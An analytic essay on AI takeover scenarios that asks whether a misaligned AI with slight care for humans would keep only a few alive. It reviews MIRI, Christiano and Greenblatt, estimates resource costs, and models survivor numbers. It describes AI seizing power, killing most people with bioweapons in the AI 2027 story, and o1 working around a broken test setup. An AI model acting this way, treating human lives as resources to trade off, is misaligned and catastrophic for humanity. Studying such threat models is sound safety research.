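# Would a slightly caring AI keep only a few humans alive?

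## The prediction that a few humans would be kept, and where it comes from

Some researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence think that AI systems could one day take control of the world against the wishes of their builders. They disagree about what would then happen to the roughly eight billion people alive at the time. Many expect the AI not to care about humans at all, in which case everyone would die. Others expect it to care a little, and think this might well be enough for it to keep people alive, since doing so would take few resources. An intermediate prediction is that an AI with some slight concern for humans would let most people die while it seized the planet's resources, and would then keep a small population of survivors, or make new humans later from stored brain scans or genomes.

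*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast by the AI Futures Project, ends in something close to this prediction. For a while its AI runs a booming robot economy and people live in comfort on a basic income. In early 2030 the AI starts covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. After about three months it finds the remaining people too much of an obstacle and releases a dozen biological weapons, which kill most of them within hours. Robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies "for future study or revival". A few years later datacentres and particle colliders cover the Earth's surface, a memory bank holds the genomes of its former animals and plants, and engineered creatures that only resemble humans sit in imitation offices, approving of everything they see. If those creatures were a few thousand ordinary people, the ending would match the prediction. But the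 AI in the story stores people despite having almost no interest in what humans want, much as most people have none in what insects want, so storage alone is poor evidence of care.

The forum essay *An appeal to AI superintelligence* explicitly raises the idea that an AI might keep only a small number of humans. It responds to the argument that an AI should preserve humanity because it might find a use for people later and would then have to recreate them. The author doubts that this would justify the resources needed to sustain nearly eight billion people, and suggests that the argument works better for a "small but genetically viable population", which the AI would keep in case it needed humans later. Similarly, an AI that feels affection for humans may not need eight billion of them if all it wants is for humans to exist.

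### The terms of the argument

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, defines takeover as the seizure of effectively all the power of Earth's civilisation by AIs that go egregiously against their developers' intentions and that no other human group controls. He excludes cases where the AIs buy that power from humans in deals they largely honour, and cases where uploads (human minds running on computers) hold an appreciable part of it.

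Once in charge, the AI would probably build up industry. The human economy doubles every twenty years or so, but a car factory today needs under a year to turn out cars that together weigh about as much as the factory itself. *AI 2027* takes this as a hint that an economy made wholly of robots could double in a year or even in weeks. In this debate, "industrial expansion" means growth of this sort, which could kill people without anyone intending it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe the process in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their scenario, the AI boils off the oceans to cool its computers and turns the planet's matter into space probes. It may also build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors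 around the Sun, which would leave little light for plants on Earth.

The AI would hurry because the reachable universe, which is all the matter and energy that probes leaving Earth could ever get to, is shrinking. Cosmic expansion is accelerating, so galaxies keep moving out of reach, and an AI that starts later ends up with slightly less. When people in this debate speak of a billionth of an AI's resources, they mean a billionth of everything it will ever have from the reachable universe, and that share is much more than the Earth. Slight care is a preference about humans just strong enough that the AI would devote only about that share to it.

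### From everyone to no one

In the mildest outcome of a takeover, everyone goes on living on Earth and humans lose only their say over the future. That loss may still be large. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another forum essay, argues that an AI which chose to keep humanity could look after it as well as the resources allotted to it permit, but that with a small allotment no human could ever grow to match the AIs in charge. The AI would use fewer resources if it moved everyone into shelters and wrecked the planet anyway. Greenblatt thinks it would use fewer still if it scanned everyone's brain and ran the minds as uploads, which nobody can yet do for a human. The remaining outcomes, in descending order, are the remnant population, a gap with no living humans followed by a restart from records, and the permanent loss of humanity.

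Extinction and mass death are separate questions because either can happen without the other. If an AI kept only 10,000 people alive, more than 99.999 per cent of humanity would die, but humanity would not be extinct. An AI could also let everyone live out a normal lifespan but allow no more children. Humanity would then be gone within about a century, even though the AI had killed nobody.

Greenblatt counts as death any change made to people without their informed consent that they would consider as bad as dying, or that turns them into someone extremely different. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. Being uploaded counts as death if the person did not consent and would still object on reflection. Extinction means that every human in the universe is dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. It is not extinction if people with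 full information choose to stop existing or to turn themselves into something very inhuman. He also excludes humans the AI later makes or simulates who do not really derive from anyone now living, so creating replacements would not undo an extinction.

| Fate | People now alive | Humanity, on Greenblatt's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays on Earth | Live | Survives |
| Everyone moves to shelters | Live | Survives |
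| Everyone becomes an upload | Those who accept it live; those who would object on reflection die | Survives if anyone accepts it |
| The AI keeps a few | Almost all die | Survives if the group lasts 300 years |
| The AI restarts humans later | All die, unless it revives them from scans they would accept | Extinct if the new humans do not derive from living ones; otherwise unclear |
| Nobody survives | All die | Extinct |

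Oddly, under the 300-year limit, a remnant that dwindled away in year 400 would count as survival. The wording does not settle whether it would also count if the AI restarted humanity from embryos frozen today after the last adult had died. The children would derive from people alive today, but there would have been a time when every human was dead. It is also unclear whether a scan that is stored but never run would count.

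### The argument from total indifference

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) makes the case for the bottom row of the table most plainly. Soares supposes an AI that is truly indifferent to humans and all other sentient life, and asks whether it might leave them alone because it has no particular reason to kill them.

He answers that it does have a reason, because the biosphere is fuel. Citing a figure from memory, he says that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. The AI could use that energy to think faster or launch its probes sooner, and so get to a few more galaxies before they move out of reach.

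Soares has two replies to the objection that the AI could mine asteroids instead, since Earth holds very little of the available energy. First, most of the energy nearby is in the Sun, and if the AI encloses the Sun or takes it apart, Earth freezes whether or not the AI had any use for its plants and animals. Second, the AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, so harvesting the biosphere is worthwhile as long as it yields more energy than it takes to collect. He adds that the AI would have a separate reason to get rid of humans, because they might build a rival AI. Soares summarized the argument in a 2025 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

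This conditional is hard to fault, and Soares's critics mostly accept it. Greenblatt agrees that AIs with all the power, and with no motive of their own or from outside to keep humans alive, would end up killing everyone. But accepting the conditional leaves open how likely its condition is to hold. Soares himself points out that horses survived after they stopped being useful because some people enjoy having them around, and that an AI with a comparable liking for humans would not kill them. He does not argue in depth against the suggestion that an AI might care a tiny bit. He says that getting an AI to care even that much is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it, and refers readers elsewhere for the reasons. After receiving comments, he added a note at the top clarifying that the post was only about indifferent AIs.

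### How the dispute developed

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote the comment that did most to prompt that note. He replied that Soares had skipped the decisive part of the argument. Christiano argued that an AI gains so little by killing humans that even a tiny preference about them, in either direction, would outweigh the gain, and he saw plenty of ways for a mind to end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it. He still thought billions of deaths about as likely as not, but he expected them to come mainly from wars between AIs, weak AIs struggling to win, or AIs with preferences at odds with human survival, and he put less weight on pure indifference.

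Soares conceded more than the tone of the exchange suggests. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected such an AI to build an improved copy, which he would not call sparing anyone. He also did not claim to be highly confident that humanity would be denied a small future on a "spare asteroid" or in an alien zoo. That question mattered little to him compared with the loss of the rest of the universe. Another commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who owns the galaxies, so anyone who tells the public that they will almost certainly die had better be right. That seems a fair point, and it is a good reason to consider the number of deaths separately from the question of extinction. A set of polls on AI doom, published on the Effective Altruism Forum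 on 30 December 2025, linked back to the post.

Yudkowsky's position had been much the same as Soares's. In a 2023 question session on the podcast *Bankless*, he agreed that an AI would need to care only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare humanity. He compared arranging this to writing an old operating system that behaves like Windows 11 a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require someone to write all of Windows 11. His 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues against a cruder claim, that the Solar System is so large that AIs will leave Earth alone even if they are not aligned. Yudkowsky replies that a billionaire does not send a stranger $77 merely because he would never miss it, since he also has to want to send it. The essay is right about that, but it does little to answer Christiano, whose argument already assumed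 that the AI would care a little.

The book came out in September 2025, from a group that had been pessimistic for some time. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, recalls that MIRI announced "death with dignity" as its strategy in April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. MIRI's statement, *The Problem* (2025), calls human extinction the default outcome if governments do not intervene. In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's other preferences would distort a small preference for humans (*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, 2025). The AI might then preserve an altered humanity, much as people who love nature might still remove its parasites. They consider even a "terrarium" of happy humans unlikely. In the survival story they find most plausible, from *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically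 important?* (2025), an AI keeps records of the dead and sells a copy to distant aliens, who run the humans for their own purposes.

Greenblatt's notes, published the same year, have a subtitle that comes closer than anything else in this literature to half of the prediction: "Large fractions of people will die, but literal human extinction seems unlikely". He holds that slight care from the AI, or payment from outsiders who care, would probably protect people from industrial expansion, but would do much less against an AI that found killing useful for winning power or that actively wanted people dead. His view is compatible with a world where many people die and some survive, but he does not say how many a slightly motivated AI would keep, except that this depends on its exact preferences.

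One commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought the argument from "slight" care left out a step. If preserving the Earth requires giving up one galaxy out of a billion, an AI that cares slightly about humans may still care more about whatever else it could do with that galaxy's hundred billion stars. Similarly, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending one per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that he would call this a slight preference, and that by slight care he means a willingness to actually give up the billionth. He granted that an AI concerned only with how matter ends up arranged would have no such willingness, since it would give no weight to the fact that humans were using the atoms first. The commenter replied that dividing resources among the things one cares about is a fair description of what people do,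 but a poor fit for agents produced by reinforcement learning (training by reward).

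## What it would cost an all-powerful AI to spare people

Suppose an AI has no rivals left, faces no threat from humans, and is patient, so a delay matters to it only because some resources would become permanently unreachable. To spare people, it would still have to restrain its industry for a while, either to keep Earth habitable or to give itself time to move everyone somewhere safe. The length of this delay would mostly not depend on how many people it spared, since keeping Earth habitable takes as much restraint for ten thousand people as for eight billion. The AI would also have to supply energy, matter and room, and more people would need more of these. The same delay would matter far more to an AI that was impatient or racing against others.

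### The price of a delay

Even light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. Astronomers call the limit of what it can reach the event horizon. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of a tiny patch of sky, already lie beyond it. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a signal from Earth could still reach as far as 16.5 billion light years, a region that contains about 20 billion galaxies.

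The region an AI could ever reach has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the region loses roughly 3 parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year. Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies. An AI that delayed by a month would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion of everything it could ever reach, and a three-year delay would lose it about one part in 1.7 billion.

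Ord finds nearly the same proportions for any probe speed between 2 and 100 per cent of the speed of light. Waiting also wastes starlight. A star like the Sun lasts about ten billion years, so a year's wait wastes about a ten-billionth of its light. If starlight were the AI's only fuel, this would increase the loss by half. But stars turn less than a thousandth of their mass into light, so the wasted light would hardly matter to an AI that could use a decent part of the rest. The cosmology is less certain. Ord assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If the acceleration turned out to be a measurement error, there would be no finite limit on what the AI could reach. If dark energy grew stronger, the expansion of space would tear everything apart at some finite date, and acting quickly would matter more.

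Ord was writing about humanity's own prospects, and saw little reason to hurry. In *The precipice* (2020) he had already argued that the proportion of galaxies lost matters, rather than the number. A year's wait is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one part in five billion. The same should hold for a patient AI, which might well spend years testing its probes before launching any. Some of the delay needed to save people could then overlap with the time the AI would have spent testing anyway.

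In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. At Ord's rate, a five-year delay would lose the AI a billionth of the resources, and a delay of about 44 hours would lose it a trillionth. Christiano guessed that the delay would be "more like a month than a year", which is well inside that range. He thought MIRI's picture of very fast AI progress would imply a delay of hours or days, which would put the loss at around a trillionth or less.

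Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Sheltering people would take fewer resources than preserving Earth, but he puts both below a billionth of the AI's resources. Those two estimates fit Ord's rate easily, since even a full year of delay would use up only a fifth of a billionth. Keeping everyone only as uploads might take about a trillionth. At Ord's rate, that allows less than two days of delay for scanning eight billion brains, so the AI would have to do nearly all of the scanning alongside its other work.

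Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt derives the one-month delay, but a rough calculation shows how it depends on the speed of industrial growth. Earth receives about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. An AI that kept its waste heat to one per cent of that would warm the planet by roughly a degree, and could still use more than a hundred times as much energy as humanity does now. Suppose an AI with no regard for people kept growing until its waste heat equalled all the incoming sunlight, which would be lethal. It would then have a hundred times as much industry as the careful AI, a lead of between six and seven doublings. The careful AI would be about seven weeks behind if industry doubles every week, and about seven months behind if it doubles every month. If doubling takes a year, the slowest rate *AI 2027* suggests for a robot economy, the delay is nearly seven years and the loss is a little over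 a billionth.

The real delay should be shorter than this, because the careful AI could keep growing in space. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes machines that start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, mine the planet, and turn the material into solar collectors that orbit the Sun. The collectors beam back power, which speeds up the mining. Even assuming each batch of material takes five years to process, Mercury is gone after 31 years, and half of its mass is enough to surround the Sun with collectors. Launching fusion-powered probes towards every galaxy within their range would then use about six hours of the Sun's power. The AI would need Earth only to build the first machines and send them off.

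The gain from burning the biosphere for fuel, a possibility Soares raises, looks minor by comparison. By his figure, it would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight over the same area. An AI that already collected all the sunlight reaching Earth would therefore save ten days, or about five trillionths of the resources it could eventually collect. The saving would be less than a thousandth of a second for an AI with collectors around the Sun.

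### What each person would use

A human body runs on about 100 watts. Yudkowsky calculates from this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that keeping everyone now alive would take 800 gigawatts. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so humanity would need about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its output.

People need their energy as food. If crops turned one per cent of the light they receive into food, each person would need about 10,000 watts of light, and the share would rise to 2 × 10⁻¹³. That would lengthen the six-hour launch by about five billionths of a second. Humanity's present energy use, which Ord puts at 12 trillion watts, falls between the two estimates.

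The AI might also want to guard people, in case they built a rival. Carl Shulman, a researcher who took Christiano's side in the thread under *But why would the AI kill us?*, argued that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies. Even ten 100-watt guards per person would bring the total to only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output. But the guards would have to be very good, because if keeping people alive left a one-in-a-billion chance that the AI would lose everything, its expected loss would be as large as from five years of delay. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could get the risk well below that using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

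Matter is no more of a problem. At 8,000 kilograms per person, about a hundred times body weight, the air, water, walls and machinery for everyone would come to about one part in five billion of Mercury's mass. If the AI wanted to take Earth apart, it would first have to lift all this into space, which with perfect efficiency would take about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in six hours. Stored brain scans would need hardly any matter. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the connections in one brain would take up 100 terabytes. At their figure for the densest imaginable storage, a diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom, the scans of eight billion people would fit into about 130 grams.

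The AI could be much more generous than this and still lose very little. Ord's reachable region contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, and thousands of them move out of reach every second. A patient AI would lose less by giving humans an entire star permanently than by delaying its expansion by a thousandth of a second.

Reducing the population to a remnant therefore saves almost nothing in upkeep. If Earth stays habitable, it doesn't shorten the delay either. A month's delay loses the AI between two and two hundred stars per person if it protects everyone, but more than a million per person if it protects ten thousand. If the AI builds shelters instead, it has to finish them before it wrecks the surface, and eight billion places presumably take longer to build than ten thousand. If the difference is a month, the AI gains one part in 60 billion by letting nearly everyone die. That is the most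 it would gain by keeping only a few people, and it is tiny, though a slight enough preference for sparing the rest might still not outweigh it.

### The gap in the shell and the billionaire's $77

A swarm of solar collectors near Mercury's orbit would leave Earth in the dark unless the AI left a gap in it. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so letting Earth's usual sunlight through would reduce the AI's solar energy by that fraction. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion, a request Arnault would refuse.

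The fraction is slightly too low, because it includes only the light that hits Earth. The Sun is far wider than Earth, so a gap in the collectors at Mercury's distance would have to let out about one part in 70,000 of the Sun's light to keep its whole disc visible from Earth. Most of that light would miss Earth, but the AI could catch it with more collectors further out.

The other prices look like this on the same fortune:

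| What the AI gives up | Share | Out of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One month's delay | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe | $2.80 |
| One year's delay | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable universe | $34 |
| Three years' delay | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable universe | $102 |
| Sunlight for the whole Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light | $77 |
| 100 watts each for eight billion people | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's light | 0.04 cents |

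The last two rows are calculated as if the Sun were everything the AI owns. That is fair early on, but if the AI goes on to collect 10²¹ stars or more, the sunlight will be a negligible fraction of its eventual resources. Only the loss from the delay will still be a noticeable fraction.

Yudkowsky aimed the example at the "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible and took comfort from the size of the Solar System. It does refute them, because vast resources would not give an AI any interest in humans. Yudkowsky adds that if Arnault spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and there are far more things than that he could pay for. That sparing humans would take few of an AI's resources is therefore no reason to expect it to spare them.

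An AI that could get more out of Earth's sunlight than humans could offer for it would do better to take the sunlight than to trade for it. Yudkowsky considers the appeal to comparative advantage, the economic rule that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, the more productive country saves one hour of labour in 26 by trading hotdog buns for hotdogs, and its poorer neighbour saves five hours in 50. But the rule assumes that both sets of workers go on existing, and it does not show that the poorer country's labour is worth more than the land it occupies. After cars replaced horses, it was not always profitable to keep feeding the horses.

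The example also assumes an AI that wants all the light. One that was content with a few gigawatts could spare Earth without giving anything up. Yudkowsky answers that companies would treat such an AI as a failure and build another, and that training on hard problems makes AIs persistent. He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model, in which the computer it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found another flaw in the test setup, started a new copy of the target, and had it print the secret file. This is decent evidence that such training makes models persistent, but being persistent is very different from wanting a whole star. Greenblatt thinks an AI might not want to expand fast, but points out that if several AIs held power, a single one that did want to would do so unless the others stopped it.

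The example leaves open whether an AI would have any interest in humans at all. Yudkowsky acknowledges this when he writes that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something "if he wanted to", and almost everything depends on that condition. Commenters on *The Sun is big* debated the point. One noted that Arnault has given eight-figure sums to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another recalled that an earlier version of the example, with Bill Gates as the billionaire, had addressed this by saying that Gates gives plenty away, but for his own purposes and not to you. A third objected that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, and thought this request easier to grant than a gift to a stranger. That seems right about people, but it applies to an AI only if the AI gives some weight to who was there first,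 and we can't tell from the arithmetic whether it would.

### Galaxies, computers and complicated plans

Three galaxies a year is a tiny fraction of what an AI could reach, but as the commenter with the peaches and apples pointed out, it is a great deal to give up for one planet. These are the least attractive galaxies, since they lie at the very edge of the reachable region, where a probe would arrive more than a hundred billion years from now and could never send anything back. But they still contain more than a hundred billion stars between them, and an AI that compares them directly with Earth may well prefer the stars. This objection describes the same loss in galaxies instead of as a fraction of the total. Greenblatt answered that caring slightly means being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, whatever they could be used for. Whether an AI would care in that way depends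 on its preferences.

Another commenter under Greenblatt's notes made a similar argument about computing, estimating that a kilogram of matter could eventually perform at least 10³⁵ operations a second. If a person needs 8,000 kilograms to live in minimal comfort, keeping them alive for one second means forgoing about 10³⁹ operations, which the commenter equated with three billion years of work by all the world's computers. The commenter concluded that humans in physical bodies have no chance after a takeover.

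The number is startling, but it comes from applying the same enormous factor to every kilogram, including those the AI keeps, so people's share is unchanged. Eight billion people with 8,000 kilograms each would use less than one part in 10³⁶ of the mass of the stars within reach, and so less than that share of the computing that mass could do. The AI could also use this matter after people had finished with it, if it was willing to wait. Ord explains that an AI trying to get the most computing out of a given store of energy might do best to wait more than a trillion years before starting, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy when the surroundings are colder, and the universe will go on cooling until about then. An AI following this strategy would have little urgent need for the atoms in people's bodies, though other physicists dispute the strategy's benefits.

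Greenblatt replied by asking whether humans who found a planet of aliens would kill them all to turn the planet into computers. He thought they would not. The commenter was less sure, and imagined aliens set on turning themselves and their children into paperclips, whom many humans would want to stop by force. This is a reasonable worry about meddling, but those humans would be intervening to save the children, not to use the aliens' matter. The computing argument does give an AI a reason to prefer uploads to bodies, which agrees with Greenblatt's estimates of the resources needed.

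A subtler objection is that sparing people would make the AI's planning harder. Problems tend to get disproportionately harder as they gain parts. A double pendulum, for example, is much harder to predict than a single one, and a game with many players is harder to solve than a game with two. Humans would add a part to a great many of the AI's problems for as long as they lived. Some people go further and argue that an AI would use more resources working out how much sunlight to leave for humanity than the sunlight was worth.

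This last claim is wrong by a wide margin. A human brain uses about 20 watts. A million minds that efficient could discuss the question for a year on the energy that passes through the gap in the shell in four thousandths of a second. The broader point about complexity is harder to quantify. If allowing for humans made all of the AI's planning one per cent slower during the 31 years it took to dismantle Mercury, the AI would finish about four months late, a loss of one part in 16 billion. Most of its plans would not involve humans, though. A probe on its way to another galaxy doesn't need a model of human behaviour, and keeping factories out of a region is much simpler than predicting what the people inside it will do.

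The remaining part of the objection, which Greenblatt raises himself, concerns attention. People and organisations almost never do a good job on extremely small priorities that need few resources and have little to do with their other work, because organising anything takes some effort. An AI might likewise know that it was slightly motivated to keep humans alive and still never get round to it. Greenblatt considers this plausible but unlikely, since an AI already directing a vast industrial expansion may be better able than a human organisation to take on one more small task.

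## How the form of an AI's care sets the number of people kept

An AI that chose to spare people would still have to decide how many. Upkeep hardly limits the number, since even eight billion bodies need so little energy. The number depends more on how much the AI values the ten-thousandth survivor, or the billionth, once it already has all the others. A small model can illustrate this, though nobody knows whether a real AI's preferences would fit a formula at all.

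### A model of the choice

Suppose the AI keeps n people, where n can be anything from zero to the eight billion now alive. If it keeps anyone, it pays a fixed cost F, which is mainly the delay to its industry, and each person then adds an upkeep cost c. V(n) is the most the AI would pay to have n people rather than none. All of these are fractions of the AI's resources. The AI picks the n that gives the largest value of

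V(n) − (F + c·n)

and keeps nobody if this is negative for every n.

Under the simplest kind of person-level care (care about each existing person), everyone is worth the same amount v, so each extra person adds v − c. If v is larger than c, the AI gains from every person it adds, so it does best by keeping everyone. If v is smaller, it keeps no one. The total gain must also cover F, the fixed amount of resources the AI gives up however many people it saves, and this is easiest when everyone is included. If F is a month's delay, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the AI's resources, a value of 2 × 10⁻²¹ per person is enough to justify saving eight billion people. To justify saving only ten thousand, each would have to be worth 800,000 times as much. An AI of this kind would never choose to keep only a few people, though it might end up doing so if it failed to reach most people in time.

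Species-level care, which is care that humanity continues to exist, gives a very different answer. Suppose the AI places a value S on having at least m people and no value on having more. It then keeps exactly m people, as long as S is greater than F + c·m, because each additional person uses some resources and adds nothing the AI values. But this result is fragile. Once the AI has committed the fixed resources F to preserving the species, feeding everyone else takes almost nothing more, so even a faint dislike of killing people would be enough to make it keep them. That dislike could be far weaker than the billionth that people in this debate call slight and still outweigh an extra month spent sheltering everyone. The AI therefore stops at m people only if it cares somewhat about humanity and almost exactly zero about individuals.

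Care with diminishing returns falls between these two cases. The first thousand people matter more to the AI than the next thousand. A convenient formula is V(n) = w·ln(n), in which every doubling of the population is worth the same amount. The formula is undefined at zero people, so it applies only to one or more people. An extra person is worth w/n, and the AI stops adding people when this falls to c. It therefore keeps n = w/c people, or everyone if w/c is more than the number alive.

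Suppose w is a billionth and each person needs 100 watts. If c is the fraction of the Sun's output that one person needs, it is about 2.6 × 10⁻²⁵, and w/c is nearly four million billion people, so the AI keeps everyone. If c is instead the fraction of the world's present energy use, which is about 2 × 10¹³ watts, it is 5 × 10⁻¹², and the AI keeps 200 people.

| Energy the AI counts as its own | Watts | People kept when w is a billionth |
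|---|---|---|
| Present world energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 200 |
| One per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 20,000 |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 million |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Everyone |

The AI cares about people to the same degree in every row. Under this formula it always spends the fraction w on upkeep, and a billionth of today's energy use is 20 kilowatts, which feeds 200 people. To feed everyone on that fraction, the AI would need about 8 × 10²⁰ watts in total, or 25 doublings of today's energy use. If its industry doubled every month, this would take a little over two years. Billions of lives could therefore depend on whether the AI settled the number of survivors at the start of those two years or at the end.

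But only a short-sighted AI would decide how many people to keep based on its initial income. Feeding everyone would take four per cent of today's energy. A month later, after one doubling, it would take two per cent, then one, and so on. In total, this would delay the AI's growth by less than two days and lose it about a trillionth of everything it could ever reach. A patient AI with w at a billionth would accept that loss. It would also have reason to postpone the decision, because it could reduce the population later but could not bring back the dead unless it had stored them. The figure of 200 applies to an AI that discounts the future steeply, or one that decides early and never reconsiders.

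A patient AI is also unlikely to keep a very small group under this formula. Suppose that sparing anyone delays the AI by a month, and that sheltering all eight billion people adds another month, with smaller groups adding proportionally less. The AI would accept the first month's delay only if w were at least roughly a trillionth. At that value it would keep about 400 million people, a small minority of humanity but more than the present population of the United States. If it cared any less, it would keep nobody. To keep only a few thousand, the AI would have to be impatient, or be satisfied once the number of survivors reached some threshold.

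Diminishing returns have a loose parallel in present systems. *Utility Engineering* (2025) examined how language models trade off different quantities of things, including human lives. The researchers fitted a logarithmic curve to each kind, then worked out exchange rates between them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued a life in the United States well below one in China, and one in China below one in Pakistan. If an AI applied the formula above to each nationality separately, the number of survivors from each would be proportional to the weight given to its lives. The parallel is loose because the researchers chose the logarithmic shape before fitting it, and because a model's stated choice between two sets of lives does not show what it would give up to save either.

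### How few people could last

An AI satisfied by humanity's continued existence would have to work out how many people that takes. Biologists call this number the minimum viable population, the smallest population they expect to survive for a stated time without becoming dangerously inbred. Geneticists usually start from the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one does. The effective size is generally much smaller than the headcount because some individuals never breed and others have many offspring.

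The best-known guide is the 50/500 rule, which the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed in 1980. Inbreeding rises by 1/(2Nₑ) per generation, where Nₑ is the effective size, so an effective size of 50 limits the rise to one per cent. *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study of chimpanzees in Guinea-Bissau, explains that an effective size of 500 should leave a population enough genetic variation to adapt to new conditions over the long term. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, proposed doubling both numbers, with the lower one meant to limit the loss of fitness from inbreeding to ten per cent over five generations.

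*Spatio-Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters in England and Wales, reports that other geneticists think the original numbers are high enough. *Long-distance pollen and seed dispersal and inbreeding depression in Hymenaea stigonocarpa*, which assesses a Brazilian savannah tree, cites Caballero, Bravo and Wang for a short-term figure of 70. Part of the difficulty is purging, in which natural selection removes harmful genes once inbreeding has exposed them. *On the consequences of ignoring purging on genetic recommendations* (2015) examines how leaving out purging affects such rules.

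The headcounts are much larger. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* describes a review of 102 species in which Frankham found that effective size averaged only about a tenth of the actual population. The 50/500 rule would then require 500 individuals in the short term and 5,000 in the long term, and the doubled version 1,000 and 10,000. The same paper reports that Reed and colleagues estimated minimum viable populations for 102 vertebrate populations, with a median of 5,816 adults and a mean of 7,316. These are averages for wild animals whose breeding nobody managed.

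People who design starships have estimated how many humans a lasting population needs, because the crew of a slow ship would have to reproduce for many generations. The anthropologist John Moore suggested 150 to 180 people, starting with young, childless couples who would have their children late. Smith (2014), in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*, used formulas from population genetics, allowed for five generations and at least one severe catastrophe, and arrived at 14,000 to 44,000. He recommended 40,000, of whom 23,400 would be of breeding age, and treated those 23,400 adults as the effective size. That is more than half of the headcount, compared with the tenth that Frankham found among wild species, so Smith's crew has a very large genetic reserve.

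Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, got a much lower number by simulating a 6,300-year voyage to the nearest known planet outside the Solar System. Each year, their program randomly selects who dies, pairs up men and women of permitted age, rejects couples who are related, and checks whether each remaining couple conceives. The ship holds 500 people. Women may have three children on average while there is room, and none when the ship is nearly full. In year 2500 of the voyage, a disaster kills 30 per cent of those on board. They ran the simulation a hundred times for each starting crew. No mission with fewer than 14 couples arrived, about half of those with 25 couples did, and 94 to 98 per cent succeeded once the crew numbered 68 or more, with every run succeeding at 98 people.

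A hundred successes in a hundred runs would be unsurprising even if the true failure rate were two or three per cent. Marin and Beluffi also leave out mutation, natural selection and genetic drift (random changes in how common each gene is), so they call 98 a lower limit. *World ships* (2020), a review of designs for such vessels, repeats the warning. Marin and Beluffi's comparison of rules for having children may be more useful here. Under Moore's fixed rule of about two children per woman, a crew of 150 died out within a tenth of the journey, and a crew of 14,000 died out by about year 1300 of the journey. With flexible rules and a longer period for having children, 150 people lasted indefinitely. At least in this simulation, good management mattered more than a hundredfold difference in numbers.

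Some researchers have estimated how many people a Mars settlement needs to do the work of surviving. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, compared the hours of work that survival would require with the hours settlers would have. Larger groups do better because they can share what they build. He put the minimum at 110 people, according to *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024). *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) simulated settlers with different skills and personalities for 28 years, and counted a colony as stable if it kept at least ten members or quickly recovered to ten. The smallest starting group that stayed stable had 22 people, according to *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth*. Neither number is very relevant to a population that an AI looks after, since the AI could do all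 the work itself.

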